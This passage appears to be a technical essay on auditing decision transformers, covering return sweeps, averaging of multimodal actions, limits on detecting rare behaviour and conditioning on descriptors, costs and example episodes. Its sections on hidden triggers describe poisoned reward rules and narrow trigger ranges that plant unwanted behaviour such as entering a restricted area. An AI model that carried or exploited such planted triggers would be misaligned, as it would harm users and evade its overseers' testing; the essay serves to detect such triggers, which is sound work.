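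All these comparisons concern high returns. To test which behaviours the decision transformer kept, the tester can train a behaviour-cloning model on each return band and compare its runs with the transformer's at the same return level. Equal scores would support only the claim about return level, so the tester also needs to measure the distribution distances.

### Rare successes in random play

Chen and colleagues tested the model in Key-to-Door, a grid world with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, then crosses an empty second room. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door in the third room, but only if it took the key. All the training data came from an agent that acted at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

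| Training data | Decision transformer | Clone of successful episodes | Clone of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 episodes | 71.8% | 69.9% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 episodes | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.6% |

About 310 of the 10,000 episodes in the larger dataset (3.1%) are successes. The decision transformer could therefore reproduce on request an outcome that was rare in its data. Cloning only the successes worked just as well, so the failures seem to have contributed little.

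Chen and colleagues report that the methods produced near-optimal paths, although the successes in the data were random walks that happened to pass the key and the door. This supports a claim about the level of success but contradicts the claim about how it was achieved. An auditor who inferred from the success rate that the data contained efficient solutions would be wrong.

A model trained on random paths can produce direct ones. Suppose an agent in a corridor is two squares from its goal and has four random steps left, each forwards or backwards. Of the 16 possible sequences, six reach the goal, and five of those six begin with a step forwards. A model that learned this data perfectly and sampled its actions would begin with a step backwards one time in six, as the recorded successes did. A model that always took the most probable action would walk straight to the goal, using only recorded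 steps but leaving out the wandering.

The success rate of the clone trained on all episodes also suggests that the models didn't reproduce the random walk faithfully. A perfect clone of a random agent should succeed 3.1% of the time when it samples its actions, but this one succeeded about half as often. A test of the manner claim should therefore sample actions from the full distribution, even if taking the most probable action gives better scores.

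### When two behaviours merge into one that nobody showed

Suppose a band of poor episodes contains two drivers who reach the same point on a road. One steers hard left, recorded as −1, and the other hard right, recorded as +1. They appear equally often and earn the same return. If the model predicts a steering value a, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1$$

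This is smallest at a = 0, so the model steers straight ahead, as in Schmidhuber's obstacle example. Steering straight replaces both recorded behaviours. It may even score better than either, for example if both drivers left the road, and the curve would then show it as an ordinary miss of the requested return.

If the right-hand driver earned somewhat more, a higher requested return would make right turns more common among the matching episodes. When the share of right turns is p, the best steering prediction is 2p − 1. As the requested return rises, the predicted steering moves smoothly from left to right through angles that no recorded driver used. A plot of steering against requested return would look like continuous adjustment, although the data contains only two behaviours.

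Work on robot imitation has repeatedly found this averaging. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) shows a clone trained with squared error that outputs an action of 0 in such a case. *ABC* (2022) includes a navigation test in which demonstrators headed for two different targets. The clone predicted −0.07, about the mean of their actions, and failed to earn a meaningful reward. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) reports the same averaging in a network that outputs a single bell curve instead of a single number. None of these clones received a target return, but a target return can't help when both behaviours earned the same amount.

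**When history helps.** If each driver keeps to one side, the earlier actions in the context show which driver the model is following. Suppose the recorded steering scatters around −1 or +1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. After actions a₁ to aₜ, the best prediction under squared error is

$$\hat{a}_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{a_1 + \dots + a_t}{0.3^2}\right)$$

A model that starts at exactly 0 stays there, because its past actions fit both drivers equally well. A slight lean at the start is enough to push it to one side. With a first action of 0.1, the next prediction is 0.80 and the one after that is almost exactly 1. But a deterministic model goes to the same side every time from that start state, so the other behaviour never appears there. Varying the start states can show whether the model ever produces it.

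With discrete actions, the network can keep both turns, but the tester must sample from its probabilities, because always taking the most probable action removes one of them. If neither the context nor the state shows which way the model has been turning, it picks a side at random at each step, and five steps in a row go the same way only one time in 16. *Behavior Transformers* therefore combines a mixture of several action clusters with a context of past observations.

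Splitting a continuous action into discrete parts can also produce combinations that are absent from the data. Suppose one driver turns left at high speed and another turns right at low speed. If the network chooses steering and speed independently, half its actions will pair one driver's turn with the other's speed.

*Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024) notes that researchers turned to several other losses because squared error failed. Some imitation models add a latent variable, an extra input that selects among behaviours. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* proves that such a model keeps the demonstrated behaviours distinct only if this variable carries information about the action taken during training. A return-to-go carries that information only to the extent that the behaviours earn different returns.

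The tester can look for averaging without a simulator. They first find recorded contexts that have similar states and returns-to-go but whose actions form separate clusters. They then feed these contexts to the model and measure the distance from each predicted action to the nearest recorded action. In the driving example, most recorded actions would be much less than 0.3 from their nearest neighbour, while a prediction of 0 would usually be much further from any recorded action.

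### Experiments that vary the mixture

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) varied the proportions of good and poor data directly in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They trained on growing shares of the D4RL locomotion data, starting with the best episodes. The decision transformer needed about the best 20% to reach its top score and didn't get worse as they added the rest, whereas plain behaviour cloning got much worse. In a separate test, adding an equal amount of random data lowered the decision transformer's score by less than 10%.

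In their robot-arm data from human demonstrators, by contrast, the reward is fixed and comes at the end, so a skilled demonstration and a clumsy one have the same return and differ mainly in length. The decision transformer's success rate was 53.5% when trained on the better demonstrators alone and 72.2% when trained on the better, middling and worse ones together. More data evidently helped, but no one could have requested the better demonstrators' style by setting a target return.

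In 2026, two groups varied the share of expert data. Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues, in *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mixed expert and random episodes for a simulated robot arm, keeping the total at a million steps. With 25% expert data, the model still succeeded more than 80% of the time at pushing and lifting objects. They report a sharp drop below that share, but the only lower share they tested was zero, so the drop could start anywhere between 0 and 25%.

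In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, Su, Deng and Sun (2026) trained a decision transformer to set traffic lights for an emergency vehicle crossing a simulated grid of 16 junctions. Its training data mixed episodes from an expert controller, a noisy version of that controller and random actions.

| Expert / random / noisy | Travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 118.5 |
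| 90 / 5 / 5 | 96.2 |
| 70 / 15 / 15 | 88.6 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 91.4 |
| 30 / 35 / 35 | 98.7 |
| 0 / 50 / 50 | 126.3 |

Su and colleagues conclude that the model needs poor episodes to learn what distinguishes a high return from a low one. That can't fully explain the first row. They describe their expert as greedy, and the greedy controller in their comparison took 98.7 seconds. If the two are the same, the model trained only on expert data was 20 seconds slower than the controller it imitated, even though copying a single controller doesn't require telling returns apart. The requested return may have been outside the expert's range, or the model may have had no examples of recovering from a mistake. A return sweep of the expert-only model would test the first possibility.

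The paper also reports that the model beat its best training episodes, with 72.4 seconds at the highest target against an average of 94.2 for the top 1% of expert episodes. But the greedy controller's times had a standard deviation of 12.3 seconds, so its fastest 1% should average about 66 seconds if the times are roughly normal. The top 1% may instead be the episodes with the highest return, which also depends on queues. In that case, the comparison doesn't show that the model was faster than anything in its data.

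The sampling scheme drew equal numbers of episodes from each quartile of returns to keep expert episodes from dominating. This leaves the expected proportions unchanged, because quartiles contain equal numbers of episodes by definition. Rebalancing requires sampling equally from bands that each span an equal range of returns.

Both 2026 comparisons scored each mixture by how well the model performed the task, so they don't show whether the poor behaviour survived. A retention test would train one model per mixture, request low returns as well as high ones, and measure how far the model's low-return episodes are from held-out poor episodes. It should vary the number of poor episodes separately from their share, because in Key-to-Door the decision transformer did much better with ten times as many successful episodes, even though their share of the dataset was about the same.

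## What the sweep leaves unexplored

Comparing runs with recorded episodes can only test behaviour that appears in the runs. Many different behaviours can produce the same return, so a model may be capable of much that no return sweep brings out.

### Counting the behaviours a sweep can reach

The tester can measure this blind spot by sorting the recorded episodes into a grid of ten return levels by ten levels of a second descriptor, such as stride length. Suppose the data fills 40 of the 100 cells. If the model and the simulator are both deterministic, a sweep of ten targets from one start state shows at most 10 of those cells, even if the model tracks its requests perfectly. The model may have lost the behaviour in the remaining cells, or it may still produce it from other start states.

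Each additional start state adds one episode per target. With 100 start states there are 1,000 episodes, enough in principle to fill all 40 cells, but changing the start may not change the behaviour much. Macé, Pierrot and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Quality-Diversity Transformer* for a deterministic model that takes a requested end position instead of a return. They requested the same end position for a four-legged robot ten times, from slightly different starts. The robot's end positions were 2.0 units apart on average, on a plane 30 units wide where two random points would be about 15.6 units apart. The varied starts therefore reached only positions near each request. A return-conditioned model may vary more, because a requested return constrains behaviour less than a requested end position does.

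Sampling actions lets one target produce several behaviours from the same start. If the recorded episodes at one return level fall equally into four cells and the model reproduces those shares, 16 runs have a 96% chance of showing all four. Uneven shares require more runs for the same chance. A model trained with squared error outputs a single action, so there are no alternatives to sample, and it may already have averaged the recorded behaviours. Adding noise to its actions would test how it copes with disturbances, not which other behaviours it learned.

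The number of filled cells also depends on how finely the tester divides the grid. For comparison, the tester can draw the same number of recorded episodes as runs at each return level and count the cells they fill. If 1,000 recorded episodes fill 38 cells and 1,000 runs fill 15, the difference can't be due to too few runs. Cells that only the model fills belong in a separate list because they contain behaviour that isn't in the data.

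### Limits on rare behaviour

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each of n independent episodes, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with not seeing it:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 700 episodes, the limit is about 0.43% per episode, so a user who ran the model 10,000 times could still see the behaviour about 43 times. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes.

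This limit applies only to the conditions tested, in the proportions tested. If the 700 episodes consist of 100 at each of seven targets, a behaviour that occurs at only one target had 100 chances to appear, and the limit for that target is about 3%. The limit is also about 3% if the tester reused the same 100 start states at every target and the behaviour depends only on the start state. Shared starts make targets easier to compare, so the tester may want to keep them and look for rare events in a separate batch of runs with new starts.

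The limit also holds only if the tester would have recognised the behaviour. If the logged descriptors catch only half of its occurrences, the limit for 700 episodes with none seen doubles to about 0.85%.

### When the number stands for something else

In some tasks the model can use the requested return as information about the task. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, suspected this in Dark-Room, a grid world where the agent sees its own coordinates but not the goal. In the 10 × 10 version, the agent starts in a corner and has 100 steps. It earns a point for each step on the goal square, whose position differs from task to task.

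In one paper, the decision transformer's target return was drawn before each episode from a normal distribution with mean 90 and standard deviation 5. This worked better than a fixed target. The paper assumes that a fixed target biased the model towards particular goal locations, but doesn't test this.

The rules of the task make the explanation plausible. An agent that walks straight to a goal d steps away and stays there earns about 100 − d points. A return of 90 therefore suggests a goal about ten steps from the corner, and nine squares lie exactly ten steps away. A slower agent can also earn 90 from a nearer goal, but the agents that produced the data played almost optimally on this grid, so many recorded episodes should be direct.

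Suppose the model responded to a target of 90 by walking to one of those nine squares and waiting. It would earn about 90 points if the goal were there and at most 1 point otherwise, for an average of about 1 over all 100 possible goals. The model would appear to have learned nothing on an achieved-return curve averaged over goals, although it had learned quite precisely where a return of 90 comes from.

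Alternatively, the model may repeat the same failed route in every episode when the target is fixed, and any variation in its input could break the repetition, whether or not the requested return indicates a location. To distinguish between these explanations, the tester can switch off the goal reward, request every return from 82 to 99 and record where the agent stops. If the requested return indicates a location, the stopping point should move about one step closer to the corner for each extra point requested.

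The same confusion can arise wherever the best possible return depends on something missing from the model's input. Before sweeping such a model, the tester can check how well the return alone predicts the hidden feature in the training data. If the return predicts the feature well, each setting of the feature needs its own curve.

### Behaviour that no target triggers

A model's actions also depend on its state and history, and some of these may never occur in the sweep. Suppose 1% of the recorded episodes contain a warning light, and in all of them the robot drives into one corner of the room and still earns an ordinary return. If the sweep's start states never include the light, the runs look normal at every target. The rate of the behaviour in use is

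$$P(\text{behaviour}) = P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{trigger})$$

if nothing else causes it. The first factor was zero in the sweep, so the runs contain no evidence about the second. The limit of 0.43% doesn't help, because the light may be common where people use the robot.

The tester can look for triggers in the training data by measuring how far each recorded state is from the nearest state in the sweep. The most distant states lie in regions the sweep didn't reach, and the tester can let the model take over from them with several target returns, as in the history-swapping test. This won't find triggers absent from the data. Altering the inputs at random may find a few of those, but no finite test covers every possible input.

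In 2021, Chen and colleagues warned that training data may come from questionable sources, such as "reward design by nefarious actors", and that this could produce unintended behaviour because the model acts on a requested return. They didn't test this, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose an episode can earn up to 100 points for the intended task, and whoever wrote the reward rule added 50 points for entering a restricted area. The highest returns in the data then come from episodes that enter the area, so a user who requests 150 is unknowingly asking the model to enter it.

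A return sweep wouldn't expose this if the simulator used the same reward rule, since the curve could follow the diagonal up to 150. The tester should rescore the logged runs with a reward rule written independently, based on the task description. In this example, the two scores would differ above 100. Logging each part of the reward would also reveal the bonus.

Someone could also make the unwanted behaviour appear only when the requested return falls within a narrow range. If that range is one point wide and randomly placed, a grid of targets ten points apart has only a 10% chance of hitting it. It is uncertain whether a network would respond so narrowly, but a model like that of Lee and colleagues, which sorts returns into whole-number buckets, receives a distinct input for each point. The tester can feasibly do a few runs in every bucket for such a model.

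### Requesting a behaviour descriptor

One way to reach more of the filled cells is to train a model that accepts another request besides the return. Macé and colleagues' model replaces the return with a behaviour descriptor that stays the same at every step. They also tried a descriptor that changed during the episode, as the return-to-go does, and got worse results.

Macé and colleagues took their training data from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that divides the space of behaviours into cells and keeps the best policy it finds for each. Many of the stored policies behaved differently when the start changed slightly, so they also made a version of the algorithm that prefers consistent policies. They then requested 100 end positions for the four-legged robot and 50 gaits for HalfCheetah, running each request ten times. The gait descriptor is the share of time each of the two feet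 touches the ground. The table gives the average distance between the requested and achieved descriptors. The last row is a calculation for evenly spread requests.

| Method | End position (plane 30 units wide) | Gait (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest stored policy, ordinary MAP-Elites | 6.38 | 0.163 |
| Transformer trained on ordinary policies | 4.64 | 0.120 |
| Nearest stored policy, consistent version | 3.01 | 0.100 |
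| Transformer trained on consistent policies | 2.86 | 0.091 |
| Always the centre of the range | 11.5 | 0.38 |

The transformer clearly followed its requests. Macé and colleagues count a miss of up to 2 units or 0.1 as good, and by that standard its average miss was good for gaits but not for end positions. One reason is that every method missed the outermost positions, which no recorded policy had reached.

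On the end-position task, the model stayed reasonably accurate when the training episodes were thinned to 10%, but it had much more trouble reaching whole zones that had been removed from the data. A descriptor input can therefore elicit behaviour between recorded examples, but it is a poor guide to behaviour outside their range.

The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Macé and colleagues generated 300,000 episodes, or 75 million steps, to cover the space of behaviours, while most D4RL locomotion datasets have one or two million steps. The tester also has to choose the descriptor before training. This model doesn't take a return as input, so its sweep shows the range of gaits but not whether the same gait is available at both a high and a low return.

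### Requesting several rewards

Another option is to split the reward into parts and request a return for each. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, did this for simulated robots with conflicting aims, such as speed and saving energy. Their models receive a target return for each reward, along with weights for how much the user cares about each. When they gave a decision transformer the weights as a separate item in its input, it tended to ignore them. Joining the weights to every state, action and return worked better.

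Zhu and colleagues plotted requested against achieved returns for a feedforward network trained on expert data, on the five tasks with two rewards. They report that it followed requests well, both inside and outside the range of the data. However, both axes of the plot show the weighted sum of the two returns. With equal weights, 80 for speed and 20 for energy give the same sum as 20 and 80, so a model could swap the two and stay on the diagonal, and an auditor would need a separate plot for each reward to detect it.

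Their main score, hypervolume, doesn't show whether the model follows the requested returns either. It measures how much of the space of possible returns the model's results match or exceed, and the weights alone can evidently produce a wide range of trade-offs. In the Swimmer task, a clone that received the weights but no target returns scored slightly higher than the transformer that received both (3.21 against 3.15), though on Walker2d the transformer was well ahead (4.89 against 3.74).

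Choosing the targets is harder than in an ordinary sweep, because the robot can't maximise conflicting rewards at once. Zhu and colleagues used a straight line fitted to the expert data to choose suitable target returns for each set of weights, then tested 501 settings with five runs each. This suits a user who wants the best available trade-offs, but with two rewards, all 501 settings lie along one line through the plane of possible return pairs. An auditor interested in the mediocre combinations in the data would have to request those as well, starting with pairs that recorded episodes achieved.

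### Requesting a cost

A cost works like a reward that the user wants to limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model a target cost alongside the target return. The run-time loop subtracts each step's cost from the remaining cost, just as it subtracts rewards from the return-to-go. They found that simply adding a target cost to a decision transformer "can hardly ensure safety in practice", so they made further changes. According to *CORMA* (2026), a successor that handles several constraints at once, one of these changes is to sample actions from a bell curve, so repeated runs from the same start can differ.

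*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* plots requested against actual cost for models of this kind. Some exceeded the requested cost, some stayed far below it, and some did one or the other depending on the request. A return sweep of the same models could have missed this because it records only reward.

Part of the excess may come from the requests. The plots vary the target cost but fix the target return at that of the best recorded episode. If that episode earned 900 points at a cost of 60, asking for 900 points at a cost of 10 may be impossible, in which case the model will miss at least one target. Liu and colleagues define a curve that gives the highest return of any recorded episode whose cost stays within a given limit. If the best episode with a cost of at most 10 earned 700 points, then 700 is a fairer target return to pair with that limit.

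The diagonal is also the wrong standard for a cost. If the requested cost is a limit of 10, results of 5 and 15 are equally far from the diagonal, but only 15 breaks the limit. The tester should report how far and how often the cost exceeds the limit, and treat a cost below it as a possible loss of reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where the model learns to match both a requested reward and a requested cost, although the user wants to maximise reward and limit cost. Its method gives more weight to recorded episodes with good trade-offs between the two. This may well make the model safer to use, but an auditor should expect the model to reproduce the bad trade-offs in its data less faithfully.

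Sweeping ten target returns against ten target costs, with 100 runs of each pair, takes 10,000 episodes. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, the gap between requested and achieved values is a smooth random function of the request plus a small bias, and that the random part shrinks with the square root of the number of training episodes. The tester can therefore run fewer pairs, fit a smooth surface to the results and estimate the rest. The conditions include a nearly deterministic environment and recorded returns without sharp gaps, so the estimate is least reliable near the jumps described earlier. When test runs could do harm, the surface can also help the tester choose the next request cautiously.

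### Showing the model an example

A user can also show the model a recorded episode. Prompt-DT (Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds short pieces of demonstrations before the model's usual context to indicate the task. The Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer (Schmied and colleagues) retrieves its own examples from stored past episodes, selecting stretches that resemble the current situation and favoring those from high-return episodes.

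Schmied and colleagues examined how single examples affected a model's behaviour in Dark-Room. With the goal at (4, 6), they gave the model part of a successful episode, and it copied the beginning of the route and reached the goal. When the example ended at (9, 5) instead, the model took a different route. In both cases, its attention weights were high at the end of the example, including on the return-to-go there. The model may therefore have used the return to determine whether to copy the example, though two illustrated episodes and their attention weights are weak evidence. Elsewhere, Schmied and colleagues describe such models repeating poor actions from their context.

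If a model has a memory that carries over from one target to the next, its performance at later targets benefits from what it found at earlier ones. A sweep from low to high returns would then produce a rising curve even if the model ignored the target. Clearing the memory before each target, or loading the same stored episodes every time, would prevent this.

Examples have no natural scale, so the plot has no diagonal to compare with. The tester can instead measure how closely the run matches the example's descriptors and use an example from an unrelated task as the control. Pairing a poor example with a high target return, and a good example with a low one, shows whether the model follows the example or the target return when they conflict. However, each example is a separate test, and results from a few are weak evidence about the rest.

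### Choosing what to add

| Added request | What it can reveal | What it still misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour descriptor | Different ways of acting | Differences that the descriptor doesn't measure | Data that covers the descriptor's range |
| Several returns | Trade-offs hidden in the total | Different behaviours with the same set of returns | Finding combinations that are possible |
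| Cost | Violations at an acceptable return | Harm that the cost doesn't count | A second dimension of runs |
| Example episode | Behaviour that is hard to express as a number | Examples nobody tried | No common scale for comparing results |

All four require a model trained with the extra input, so an auditor can't add them to a finished decision transformer. To learn more about that model, the auditor still has to vary start states, histories and sampled actions.

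Before training a new model, the tester can check in the training data whether a candidate descriptor provides information that the return does not. A simple measure is the average variance of the descriptor within each return level, divided by its variance over all episodes. For HalfCheetah's speed, which the return nearly determines, this ratio should be close to zero. For a descriptor that records which of two equally good routes the agent took, it would be close to one, and a return sweep could miss one of the routes.

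The grid of recorded episodes also reduces the number of runs needed. In the example with 40 filled cells, running every combination of return and descriptor 100 times would take 10,000 episodes, but running only the combinations that occur in the data takes 4,000. A few runs per empty cell are enough to show what the model does when no recorded episode fits the request.
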